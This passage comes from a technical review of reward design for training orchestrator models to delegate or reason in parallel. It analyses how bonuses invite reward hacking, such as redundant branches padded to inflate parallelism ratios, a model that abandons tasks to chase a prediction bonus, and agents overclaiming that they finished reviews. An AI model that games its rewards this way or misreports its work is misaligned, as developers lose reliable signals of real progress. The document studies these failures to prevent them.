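| Slower solution plus a redundant 9,000-token branch | 13,000 | 22,000 | 0.41 | 0.2 |

The redundant branch earns the full bonus without saving any time, provided it runs in parallel with a part of the solution at least as long as itself. The last attempt takes longer than the serial solution but earns as much as the attempt that saves 4,800 tokens.

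Lian and colleagues discuss this risk and say they saw no clear evidence of it in their experiments. They give three reasons. The model began reinforcement learning after supervised training on good examples of parallel reasoning. Each attempt had a total limit of 40,000 tokens. The bonus was small and capped, so the reward depended mostly on correctness.

The token limit probably contributes the least. To reach the full bonus by padding alone, a serial solution needs redundant branches that add two-thirds to its length. A 24,000-token solution would then just reach the 40,000-token limit, and a shorter one would stay under it. On the six benchmarks that Lian and colleagues used, the average longest path ranged from 6,400 to 24,000 tokens. The limit rules out thousands of trivial branches, as they point out, but one or two redundant ones would usually fit.

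Their results do support the claim that the model wasn't padding heavily. Its total work averaged 1.14 to 1.25 times its longest path, depending on the benchmark, while the full bonus requires 1.67 times. A model that had learned to pad would have collected more of the bonus. However, they print one example of duplicated work. Asked to count the zeros at the end of 42 factorial, the model ran two threads that should have had different jobs, but both did the main calculation and checked the method on smaller numbers. The bonus would have rewarded this duplication, though nothing in the example shows that the bonus caused it.

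The ratio is a poor guide to time saved, even without deliberate padding. Lian and colleagues compared it with the speed-up over a separate model they trained to reason serially on the same problems.

| Benchmark | Total work ÷ longest path | Speed-up over the serial model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Minerva Math | 1.14 | 1.53 |

On AIME 2025, nearly all of the apparent gain disappears, because the parallel model wrote 27,300 tokens per problem and the serial one 24,600. Planning the threads takes tokens, and threads without access to each other's output repeat work. On Minerva Math, the ratio understates the gain, since the parallel model wrote less in total than the serial one. Lian and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the critical path with a serial baseline. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* does this with its step reduction ratio, which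 divides the number of steps a single agent takes by the number on the parallel system's critical path. Padding can't raise this ratio, because neither number includes work off the critical path.

Token counts still leave out some of the delay. On another benchmark, MATH500, ThreadWeaver's speed-up measured in tokens was 1.23. On 50 of those problems, its speed-up measured in time was 1.14, as it took 142 seconds per problem with its threads spread over four processors and 162 seconds running serially on one.

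Lian and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the longest path if hacking appears. They think this might work better than the ratio, but they worry that the penalty would be hard to scale against a reward for correctness and could penalize long reasoning on problems that need it.

### Paying for tokens in parallel branches

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a penalty, keeps ThreadWeaver's acceleration bonus, and also rewards the model for the share of tokens it writes in parallel branches. A branch can be a subtask, which solves a necessary part of the problem, or a trial, which tests one of several competing ideas, most of which may fail. Trial branches make padding harder to define, because a failed one may have been worth trying.

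The reward for an attempt is

$$R = -1 + 2\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\left(1 - \alpha z_T + \beta_{\text{sub}}\, z_{\text{sub}} + \beta_{\text{trial}}\, z_{\text{trial}} + \min(\rho\eta,\ \rho_{\text{clip}})\right).$$

A wrong answer gets a reward of −1, whatever its structure. For a correct answer, $z_T$ is the length of the longest path, and $z_{\text{sub}}$ and $z_{\text{trial}}$ are the shares of tokens in the two kinds of branch, each measured in standard deviations above the mean. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for a long path, and the two $\beta$ weights set the rewards for parallel branches.

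The share of tokens in parallel branches is even easier to inflate than the ratio of total work to critical path. If a 12,000-token solution has half its tokens in branches, adding a redundant 8,000-token branch raises the share from 50% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues' format also permits a parallel region with only one branch, so a model could put nearly all of its serial reasoning there and reach a share close to 100% with no parallel work. They don't report that their model did this.

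They do report what happened with and without the charge for a long path. The figures below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Total work ÷ longest path | Longest path (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.27 | 14,100 | 78.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta_{\text{sub}} = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0$ | 1.75 | 16,600 | 80.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta_{\text{sub}} = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.60 | 13,200 | 78.0% |

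Without the penalty, the ratio rose by 38%, but the longest path also grew by 18%, so the model's answers arrived later even though it scored better on parallelism. Total work rose from about 18,000 tokens to about 29,000. In all six settings that Zhang and colleagues tried without the penalty, the trained model had a higher ratio and a longer path than the supervised model.

This may not be reward hacking. Accuracy rose by two points, so some of the extra tokens may have been useful, and reinforcement learning often makes models write more. The reward for branches and the acceleration bonus were both available in these runs, so their effects can't be separated. But a developer who watched only the ratio would have concluded that the model was getting faster.

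With the penalty, the path was shorter than the supervised model's in four of six settings. The two exceptions had the largest reward for branches, 0.1, which suggests that the reward and the penalty worked against each other. Zhang and colleagues' main result, an average acceleration of about 1.7, is total work divided by the longest path, so it doesn't show how much sooner Parason finishes than a serial model would.

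### Charging for total work

A penalty on critical steps alone doesn't discourage padding, and the obvious fix is to penalize total work as well. In the example of the 40 lookups, suppose the reward falls by $q$ for each critical step and by $p$ for each step of total work. Compared with working alone, the even split saves 28 critical steps and adds 2 steps of total work, so it is still better if $28q > 2p$, or $p < 14q$. The 20 dummies add 60 steps of total work and save no critical steps, so they lower the reward whenever $p > 0$. With $q = 0.005$ and $p = 0.0005$, the deductions are 0.22 for working alone, 0.156 for the uneven split, 0.111 for the padded split and 0.081 for the even split.

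The fix works less well with a ratio, because the penalty has to outweigh a bonus that rewards padding. In ThreadWeaver's case, the first redundant tokens alongside a 12,000-token solution each raise the reward by about $0.5/12{,}000$, or 0.042 per thousand tokens. A per-token penalty large enough to cancel that would deduct 0.5 from an unpadded 12,000-token solution, half of its reward for being correct. A correct 24,000-token solution would lose that entire reward. It makes more sense to replace the ratio with the length of the critical path, because a small penalty is then enough.

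*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* charges for both. Its reward is

$$R = \lambda_S\frac{S}{S_0} - \lambda_t T - \lambda_c C,$$

where $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $S_0$ is a target accuracy, $T$ is the elapsed time in seconds and $C$ is the cost in dollars. A useless agent that runs beside a slower one leaves $T$ alone but raises $C$. The orchestrator here is a small network that chooses from a fixed set of operations, so the results may not carry over to a language model that writes its own instructions. On school mathematics problems, it matched the accuracy of an earlier learned orchestrator, MaAS (93.7% and 93.4%), and cut the time from 48 seconds to 12 and the cost by 76%. Time and cost fell by the same proportion, and a separate controller that stops unneeded agents early also contributed, so we can't tell how much each charge achieved.

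Whether a penalty on extra work deters padding also depends on its form. *COLLATOR* gives a bonus that falls linearly as the workers use more tokens, between a lower and an upper bound fixed for each task. Tokens from more capable models count for more. With bounds of 50 and 100 steps in the lookup example, the even split would earn the full bonus and the padded one none. But eight dummy steps would fit under the lower bound without reducing the bonus, and an attempt already past 100 could add any number of steps with no further penalty. The soft budgets that Yuan and colleagues set for ParaManager's tokens and tool calls also leave padding within the budget unpenalized.

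*E³-Orch* (2026) avoids fixed bounds by comparing each of the orchestrator's decisions with the alternatives sampled beside it. The cost reward is the average cost of the alternatives minus the cost of this decision, divided by their standard deviation. If three plans take 42 steps and a padded one takes 102, the padded plan scores −1.7 and the others +0.6 each. The problem with dividing by the standard deviation is that the scores are almost the same if the padded plan takes only 43 steps, so one extra step is penalized about as heavily as 60.

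Any penalty on total work also penalises useful delegation. On hard tasks in Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game, delegating saved 107 seconds but took 442 more steps than working alone. If both approaches succeed, delegating earns more reward only when the penalty per step is less than about a quarter of the penalty per second. A higher step penalty would push the orchestrator back towards working alone, even though delegating finishes the task in less than half the time. It would also discourage using a subagent to double-check revenue figures. Developers therefore need to set the step penalty based on runs on their own tasks, starting low.

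A speed bonus may also be unnecessary. *From Delegation to Coordination* has none, but on BrowseComp its labels for dividing credit among subagents shortened the critical path by 24.5% compared with equal credit, and accuracy was 2.5 points higher. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that more reliable reports leave the orchestrator with fewer searches to repeat. Removing wasted work shortens the path without giving the orchestrator a measure of speed to exploit.

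The table compares the measures as rewards, leaving aside any other terms a developer might combine with them.

| Measure | What it ignores | Padding it pays for | Would a charge on total work close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical steps (Kimi Team) | Work off the critical path; tokens and tool calls within a step | None, but padding beside a slower subagent is free | Yes for padding, even at a low price; long steps need a charge on tokens |
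| Longest path in tokens (the charge in *Parason*) | Work off the path; time spent waiting for tools | None, but padding off the path is free | Yes, even at a low price |
| Elapsed seconds (*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*) | Work that runs on spare hardware | None, but padding is free while hardware is spare | Yes, and the method includes one |
| Concurrency ratio (Chi and colleagues) | Whether the path got shorter; whether the answer is right | Any busy subagent, up to the cap | Only if the charge exceeds what the padding earns |
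| Acceleration ratio (Lian and colleagues) | Whether the path is shorter than a serial solution | Redundant branches, until the ratio reaches 0.4 | Only at a price that also hurts long, honest solutions |
| Share of tokens in branches (Zhang and colleagues) | Whether the branches run at the same time | Redundant branches, and serial work placed inside one branch | Partly; serial work inside a branch adds almost nothing to the total |
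| Critical path against a separate serial run (*Beyond Sequential Interaction*) | Work off the path; the planner's own reasoning | None, but padding off the path is free | Yes for padding; the planner's reasoning has to count as well |

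## Keeping the bonus smaller than the task: gates, caps, schedules and normalisation

A designer who adds a delegation or speed bonus has to stop it from competing with the outcome reward. Giving the bonus a small weight may not be enough, because many training algorithms rescale rewards before using them, which can cancel the weight. Designers therefore also use gates, caps and schedules. A theorem from 1999 shows why they need such devices.

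### Which added rewards are safe at any size?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards a designer can add without changing the best strategy for a task. They treat a task as a series of states. For an orchestrator, a state $s$ is everything in its context so far. It takes an action $a$, such as spawning a subagent, and reaches a new state $s'$. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which is any function that gives each state a number, and adds

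$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward at every step. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, but nearly all training of language models sets it to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. With an added reward of this form, the best strategies stay the same. Any other form can make a worse strategy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The case $\gamma = 1$ shows why. An attempt gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so everything in between cancels:

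$$\sum F = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}}).$$

Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the end state must have a potential of zero in this case. The total is then $-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$ for every attempt, whatever it contains.

Klassen's slides also describe a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. This reward fails a simple check in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), which requires the added rewards to sum to zero around any loop that returns to the same state.

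A bonus for each spawn fails this check in spirit, because the orchestrator can keep spawning subagents to collect more reward. It doesn't strictly fail, because the orchestrator's context records every spawn and so it never returns to the same state. A designer could define $\Phi$ as 0.01 times the number of subagents so far, which would add 0.01 to the reward for each spawn. But the bonus would be potential-based only if the end state had a potential of zero, which would mean subtracting 0.01 per subagent when the orchestrator delivered its answer.

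With the repayment, the bonus has no effect on training methods that give each attempt a single total score, because it adds the same constant to every attempt at a task and subtracting the group mean removes it. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover any bonus that changes the resulting advantages.

Potential-based rewards can still help when training credits individual steps. For the company table, $\Phi$ could be the share of cells filled correctly so far, which rises when a useful subagent reports and doesn't change when a useless one does. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, such a reward has the same effect as giving the learner better initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The reward gives the learner a head start, much as a supervised warm start does.

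### Gates and caps

With a correctness gate, the model receives the bonus only when its final answer is right. A cap limits how much the bonus can add to the reward. Lian and colleagues use both in ThreadWeaver, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the speed bonus adds at most 0.2.

Suppose a slow method succeeds with probability $p$ and gets no bonus, while a fast method succeeds with probability $p'$ and qualifies for the maximum bonus, $B$. Without a gate, the fast method earns more on average if $p' + B > p$. With a gate, it earns more if $p'(1+B) > p$. The break-even points for a cap of 0.2 show how much accuracy could be lost:

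| Accuracy of the slow method | Break-even accuracy of the fast method, no gate | Break-even accuracy of the fast method, with gate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% |

The gate makes the most difference on hard tasks, where an ungated bonus can exceed the reward from the model's few correct answers. But even with the gate, a bonus of 0.2 can offset the loss of up to a sixth of the model's accuracy. ThreadWeaver lost far less, averaging 71.9% over six benchmarks compared with 72.2% for the serial model. If the slow method succeeds 90% of the time, lowering the cap from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce the largest loss the bonus can offset from 15 points to about 4.

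Giving the bonus a smaller weight may not stop a model from concentrating on it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study of training with several rewards at once, found that when one reward is much easier to earn, a model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. Spawning a subagent is easier than completing a table. Liu and colleagues got better results on the harder objective with a gate, which gave the easier reward only once the harder one reached a threshold. For a task with graded scores, such as the company table, the designer has to choose that threshold, and a table that scores just below it loses the whole bonus.

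The main drawback of a gate is that it weakens the bonus early in training, when the orchestrator may need it most. In the earlier example with all-or-nothing scoring, working alone succeeded 60% of the time and clumsy delegation 41%. An ungated delegation bonus would have to exceed 0.19 to make delegation worthwhile, while a gated one would have to exceed 0.46. On tasks where every attempt fails, no attempt receives the gated bonus, so it provides no training signal.

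A gate doesn't exclude padding either. A cap limits the reward for padding, but it also removes the incentive for real improvement beyond the cap. ThreadWeaver's bonus, for example, gives the model no reason to divide a problem further once the acceleration ratio reaches 0.4.

### How division cancels a small weight

Suppose four attempts at a task are all correct and earn speed bonuses of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Their total rewards average 1.0875. Some developers, including Xu and colleagues, divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.074 here. The table also shows the effect of cutting every bonus tenfold.

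| Total reward | Advantage, mean subtracted | Advantage after division | With bonuses cut tenfold, mean subtracted | With bonuses cut tenfold, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.088 | −1.2 | −0.0088 | −1.2 |
| 1.05 | −0.038 | −0.5 | −0.0038 | −0.5 |
| 1.10 | +0.013 | +0.2 | +0.0013 | +0.2 |
| 1.20 | +0.113 | +1.5 | +0.0113 | +1.5 |

The cut makes no difference after division. If the bonus is a weight $\lambda$ times a speed score $b_i$, and every attempt is correct, then

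$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(b_i - \bar b)}{\lambda\,\sigma_b + \epsilon} \approx \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\sigma_b},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the speed scores and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight appears above and below the line, so it cancels.

By comparison, on a harder task where two of four attempts succeed and none earns a bonus, the advantages after division are +1 for the correct attempts and −1 for the wrong ones. Training therefore reinforces speed on tasks the model always solves about as strongly as it reinforces correctness on tasks the model sometimes fails.

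A gate and a cap don't prevent this, because every correct attempt passes the gate and the division rescales the capped bonus. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the result for a gated, centred and clipped bonus. Such a bonus can never raise a disfavoured answer above a favoured one, but its weight nearly cancels out when all the answers in a group agree with the majority.

The weight of the bonus still matters in groups that mix failures and successes. If two attempts fail and two succeed, and one of the successes earns a bonus of 0.2, the successes get advantages of about 1.17 and 0.81. Cutting the bonus to 0.02 changes these to 1.02 and 0.98, so the faster attempt's advantage is only slightly higher. As the model improves, though, more of its groups become entirely correct, and the influence of the bonus grows even if its weight stays the same.

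Penalties have the same problem. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a reward that shrinks slightly with every token of reasoning. When every attempt is correct, tiny differences in length become full-sized advantages, which divert training from solving harder problems to slightly shortening the reasoning. A small penalty on critical steps or total work would have the same effect.

Concentrating on speed once the model always gets a task right can teach habits that spread to harder tasks, because the same weights handle both. If padding can raise the measure used for the bonus, the amplified signal may not even produce speed.

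### When every attempt fails

Without a gate, the same thing happens in groups where every attempt is wrong. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based world. Finishing the task earned 10 points. The model also earned a small bonus when it predicted what it would see next better than it had at the previous step. These bonuses largely cancelled, so they could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1.

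The bonus resembles a potential-based reward, but its potential depends on the model's own predictions instead of the state alone, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With the usual division by the standard deviation, the models became almost perfect at predicting and stopped completing tasks. Success rates ended at 1% or less with bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. When Wang removed only the division, the model did as well as one trained without the bonus.

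Wang's training framework calculates the standard deviation over individual steps, up to 200 per group, which allows more extreme advantages than calculating it over four or eight whole attempts. The collapse might therefore be milder for an orchestrator with one score per attempt. But the result matters for anyone who plans to withdraw a delegation bonus gradually, as Kimi Team did. Kimi Team only subtract the mean, so lowering the weight weakens the bonus. In Wang's experiments, which also divided by the standard deviation, a run with a gradually falling weight still collapsed. The only schedule that avoided collapse removed the bonus early, while the model was still improving.

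### ThreadWeaver with and without the division

Lian and colleagues noticed the problem in all-correct groups and dropped the division, keeping only the subtraction of the mean. They compared the two versions on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The last column below is total tokens divided by the longest path.

| Training | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest path (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
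| With division | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 1.61 |
| Mean subtracted only | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 1.25 |

The model trained with division wrote 43% more tokens, its longest path was 11% longer, and it was less accurate, even though it looks more parallel and its ratio is close to the 1.67 that earns the full speed bonus. It was also less accurate than the serial model, which scored 78.3% with 19,400 tokens, and barely faster.

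Redundant branches would produce the same pattern, though the averages can't show whether the extra tokens were padding or longer reasoning. The accuracy gap equals one and a half problems out of 30, and each setting has only one result, so some of the gap could be chance. Still, both versions had the same gate and cap, which evidently weren't enough to keep the bonus secondary to the task once division had rescaled it.

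### Alternatives to the usual division

Removing the division by the standard deviation also has drawbacks. When one attempt out of 16 succeeds, the division raises that attempt's advantage from 0.94 to 3.9, which helps the model learn from rare successes. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, but made little difference when they were sparse and exact. Adding a speed bonus to a sparse, exact reward makes it closely spaced.

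Liu and colleagues report a less favourable result from training a small model to call tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls but didn't reliably learn the format, perhaps because the format reward was too small to have much effect. A designer wants a speed bonus to have little effect, but a format reward that weak would be a problem for an orchestrator that still can't write valid calls to its subagents.

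Their own method normalises each reward separately, multiplies the results by the designer's weights, adds them up and then rescales the totals across the whole batch of tasks. In the example of the four correct attempts, a weight of 0.1 on speed would give advantages of about −0.12 to +0.15 before the final rescaling. The weight again controls the size of the bonus, but a cap still doesn't, because the bonuses are first divided by their standard deviation.

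*TRiMS* (2026) keeps the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 0.5, the four correct attempts get advantages between −0.18 and +0.23, and cutting the bonuses tenfold shrinks these advantages about tenfold. This works as long as the batch contains enough failures. If the model solves nearly everything, most of the variation in the batch comes from the bonus, and the original problem returns.

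A hard limit also avoids the problem. Yang and colleagues' survey describes ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit from round to round. When all the attempts in a group are correct and within the limit, their scores are identical, so normalisation has no differences to amplify. However, a correct answer one token over the limit counts as a failure, so a tight limit could teach an orchestrator to skip useful checks.

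### Alternating the bonus with outcome-only training

Applying the bonus in only some training steps limits it in a way that division can't undo, because the other steps have no bonus. Lyu and colleagues apply their leaf reward in only two updates in 20. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Parallel-R1* on parallel thinking, in which a model writes several independent lines of reasoning and then summarises them. These lines aren't subagents with tools, but the designer has a similar problem, which is how to keep the model using them without rewarding pointless ones.

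Zheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several reward schedules. The alternating schedule rewards only accuracy in eight of every ten steps. In the other two, a correct answer earns 1.2 if it includes parallel thinking and 1.0 if it doesn't, and a wrong answer gets −1. The bonus averages 0.04 over the whole schedule, but because they divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, it can affect training in those two steps as strongly as a difference in accuracy would when every attempt is correct.

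Another schedule starts on easy problems with a much stricter rule. An attempt earns +1 only if it is both correct and includes parallel thinking, and −1 otherwise, so a correct serial answer scores the same as a wrong one. Training then moves to harder problems and rewards accuracy alone. The strict rule is a strong defence against serial collapse, but it would force an orchestrator to delegate even when a single search was enough.

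| Version | Attempts with parallel thinking | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, serial training | 0% | 18.5% | 14.8% | 63.6% | 83.5% |
| Ordinary model, strict rule and then accuracy only | 27.3% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 70.5% | 86.7% |
| Modified model, accuracy only | 13.6% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Modified model, alternating | 63.0% | 16.3% | 19.0% | 67.5% | 84.5% |
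| Modified model, parallel reward throughout | 80.3% | 15.2% | 17.7% | 59.4% | 81.7% |

On AIME 2024, the versions that used parallel thinking in 13.6%, 27.3% and 63.0% of attempts scored 18.3%, 19.4% and 16.3%. These results don't establish that a moderate amount is best. The middle version has the ordinary architecture, while the other two are modified to prevent each line of reasoning from reading the others. The training stages differ as well. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, more than any of these gaps. On AIME 2025 and MATH, the alternating schedule beat accuracy-only training.

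The three modified models allow a fairer comparison of rewards. The model rewarded for parallel thinking throughout training used it most, but scored worst on three benchmarks and tied for worst on the fourth. Its accuracy on AMC 2023 was ten points lower than that of the model trained on accuracy alone. The alternating schedule kept parallel thinking common without a loss of that size. With the accuracy-only reward, the use of parallel thinking dropped from 95.6% after supervised training to 13.6%, which resembles serial collapse. But this model scored best of the three on two benchmarks, so using parallel thinking less may have been the right policy.

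The ordinary model averaged 48.9% when trained with the strict rule and 46.6% without it, but adding the rule to the modified model's accuracy-only training lowered its average from 47.1% to 38.5%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the modified model learned superficial patterns on the easy problems that didn't carry over to harder ones.

Parallel thinking also moved later in the solutions as training went on. The model increasingly solved the problem first and then used parallel lines of reasoning to check the answer. Checking can be useful, but a brief check at the end is also the easiest way to earn a bonus that requires only one parallel block. The percentages in the table count all attempts that contain such a block, whether or not they needed it, and the study doesn't test whether any of the models finished sooner.

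In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues used the alternating schedule for 200 steps and then rewarded accuracy alone. Accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked at 25.6%, even as parallel thinking became less common. They conclude that the bonus had helped the model explore better ways of reasoning. The 25.6% figure is the highest point on a curve, so it probably overstates how well the method works. The decline in parallel thinking suggests that delegation may not last once the bonus for it ends.

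### An order of choices

1. Try a limit before a bonus. A limit on critical steps can make delegation worthwhile without adding a term to the reward. As Yang and colleagues point out, every added term gives the model something else to exploit.

2. If a bonus is necessary, check how the training software calculates advantages before adjusting the weight. Where it divides by the group's standard deviation, switch to subtracting the mean, or divide by the standard deviation of the batch. Otherwise a smaller weight may change very little.

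3. Put a correctness gate on any speed bonus. A delegation bonus may have to go without one at first if the orchestrator fails most of its tasks, since a gated bonus would then rarely pay. In that case, keep it brief and watch the task score.

4. Set the cap according to how much accuracy the speed is worth. If the slow method succeeds with probability $p$ and the designer will accept a loss of at most $d$, a gated bonus should not exceed $d/(p-d)$. For an accuracy of 80% and a loss of 2 points, that is about 0.026. A bonus this small will speed the model up only slowly, but raising the cap means accepting a larger possible loss.

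5. Decide when the bonus will be paid. If the orchestrator only needs help to start delegating, use the bonus early and then withdraw it. If delegation keeps fading on tasks where it still improves the result, pay the bonus in a small share of training steps.

6. Record the outcome reward and the bonus separately, along with the share of groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. In those groups the bonus may be the only thing that training responds to, and a rising total reward would hide it.

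## Checking a trained orchestrator for needless or missing delegation

By logging the outcome reward and the bonus separately, a developer can tell whether the bonus is driving training, but not whether the subagents do anything useful. To check that, the developer can plot a few curves during training, which takes little effort and gives early warning, and then rerun the finished orchestrator with some or all of its subagents removed.

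### What to plot during training

The developer should measure four things on a fixed set of tasks and plot them on the same chart: subagents per attempt, total work, critical path length, and task success (the outcome reward without any bonus). The tasks should be fixed because a change in the training tasks can move every curve even if the orchestrator hasn't changed.

| Pattern | Subagents | Total work | Critical path | Task success |
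|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful delegation | Rises, then levels off | Rises somewhat | Falls | Rises or holds |
| Serial collapse | Falls towards zero | Falls until it equals the critical path | Stays long | Stalls below what a hand-written division achieves |
| Spurious parallelism | Keeps rising | Rises with it | Flat | Flat, and may later fall |
| Trivial delegation | Rises | Barely rises | Flat | Flat |
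| Whole task handed to one subagent | Settles at one | About equal to the critical path | Slightly longer than working alone | Flat |

Useful delegation and spurious parallelism both raise the subagent count, so the count means little unless the critical path is also measured. The clearest example of spurious growth is the crafting run in which Gandhi and colleagues' count bonus sent the number of subagents out of control. The table omits one useful pattern: on questions that need a chain of searches, delegation can lengthen the critical path and still improve the answers. The developer then has to decide whether the added accuracy is worth the longer wait.

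Each kind of task needs its own chart, because a few tasks can dominate an average. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three commercial coding agents on five benchmarks. One benchmark supplied 14.6% of the hard tasks but 62.9% of the subagents created on hard tasks. The number of subagents also doesn't measure parallelism. In 24.3% of its runs, OpenAI's Codex created subagents but never had two of them active at once, although the main agent could keep working while a subagent ran.

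The curves can't show what would happen without the subagents. If success stays flat while the number of subagents rises, the new subagents may be useless, or the orchestrator may now rely on them for work it used to do itself.

### Rerunning with spawning disabled

An evaluator can separate those cases by saving the state of an attempt just before the orchestrator decides to delegate, including its context, files and tool state. The evaluator then continues from that point several times with spawning allowed and several times with it disabled, under the same limits.

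If the score falls when the orchestrator runs without subagents, the subagents were improving the answer. If the score holds but the critical path gets longer, they were saving time. If neither changes, the delegation was needless, and if the score rises, the delegation was making the answer worse.

The saved point has to come before the orchestrator makes its plan. If its context already contains a plan to give companies 1–10 to one subagent, the rerun starts with a plan it can't carry out, which makes the subagents look more valuable than they are. Long training on delegated tasks can have a similar effect, because the orchestrator may have become worse at working alone. A separate comparison with a competent single agent guards against that.

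Single reruns are too noisy to use. Suppose the true success rates are 75% with subagents and 60% without. With 20 reruns of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, as large as the difference. With 100 of each, it falls to about 6.5 points. The reruns can come from many different tasks, since the developer usually wants to judge delegation on a type of task rather than in one attempt.

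To check for missing delegation, the developer reverses the test. At the point where the orchestrator started to work alone, the developer inserts a sensible hand-written division of the task and lets subagents carry it out. If this gives better answers or finishes sooner with an acceptable amount of compute, the orchestrator has stopped delegating on tasks where it should.

### Why ordinary logs can't replace the rerun

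A training run produces thousands of logged attempts, some with subagents and some without, and it is tempting to compare their average scores. Zhang's survey explains why this doesn't work. Let $G$ be everything that has happened in an attempt up to the decision, and $R$ the final reward. The effect of spawning is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid G, \text{spawn}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid G, \text{no spawn}].$$

Each logged attempt shows only what happened after the orchestrator chose either to delegate or to work alone. If it spawned a subagent, the log doesn't show what it would have done without one.

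Averaging over many attempts doesn't show whether delegation helps, because the orchestrator chooses when to delegate. Suppose it faces 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. On easy tasks, it delegates 10% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time either way. On hard tasks, it delegates 90% of the time and succeeds in 40% of attempts with subagents and 20% without. The log contains 100 delegating attempts with 45 successes and 100 serial attempts with 83. Delegation appears to cut the success rate almost in half, although it makes no difference on easy tasks and doubles the rate on hard ones.

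Real measurements have the same problem. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 160 bookkeeping tasks with different spending limits. Raising the limit raised scores, but under any one limit, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, because hard tasks use more tokens. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether agents admit that they haven't read everything they were asked to review. When two Claude models left reviews incomplete, they explicitly overclaimed in 55.8% of the reviews with subagents and 74.1% of those without. The study warns that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, since the agents chose when to delegate and their choices varied by scenario.

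Comparing attempts at the same task can partly show whether delegation helped. If some of the 16 attempts delegate at the very start and others don't, their scores are comparable because both choices were made by chance from the same point. But later decisions follow different histories in every attempt, and a fully trained orchestrator may make the same choice all 16 times. Zhang accepts that logs can be enough if they cover both choices at comparable points, or if one makes strong assumptions.

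In work surveyed up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that gives credit for a decision not to spawn a subagent. Estimating what would have happened if the orchestrator had spawned one would take a lot of compute if done throughout training, when an attempt runs to a thousand steps or more. An audit takes less compute because it can sample a few hundred decisions.

### Dropping one subagent's report

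Disabling all spawning tests the delegation as a whole, so it can show a benefit even if only one subagent in ten was useful. Subagents can be tested separately by letting them all finish, replacing one report with a notice that nothing came back, and letting the orchestrator continue. This takes less compute than a full rerun because the other subagents don't have to run again. If the missing report was useful, the answer will be incomplete or the orchestrator will take extra steps to fill the gap.

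If you drop one report at a time, two subagents that searched for the same ten companies will both look useless, because the orchestrator still has the other report. Dropping reports in pairs or larger groups shows whether it needed at least one of them.

A report can also make no difference because the orchestrator ignored it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of orchestrators that send subagents to search the web, describes one that rejected the correct publication date of 2016 for the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* because it believed the book had come out in 2022. In other cases a subagent couldn't retrieve a page and didn't report the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed the same way. Both problems were more common with delegation than with a single agent. Telling subagents to report failures, or forbidding repeated queries, brought only limited gains. A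 developer should therefore read a few of the unused reports before calling a subagent needless, because spawning fewer subagents won't help an orchestrator that disregards good reports.

### A single agent with the same budget

Subagents use tokens, and using more tokens improves answers whether or not the work is delegated. ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude* summarises Anthropic's 2025 figures for its research system, in which a lead agent directs several searchers. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation, but token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Much of its advantage could therefore have come from using more tokens.

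In a fair comparison, a single agent gets as many tokens as the orchestrator and all its subagents use combined. The single agent also needs a way to use those tokens, such as being allowed to discard old history or make a second attempt. The controls that Jha and colleagues ran for their maze teams matched budgets this way and are a good model.

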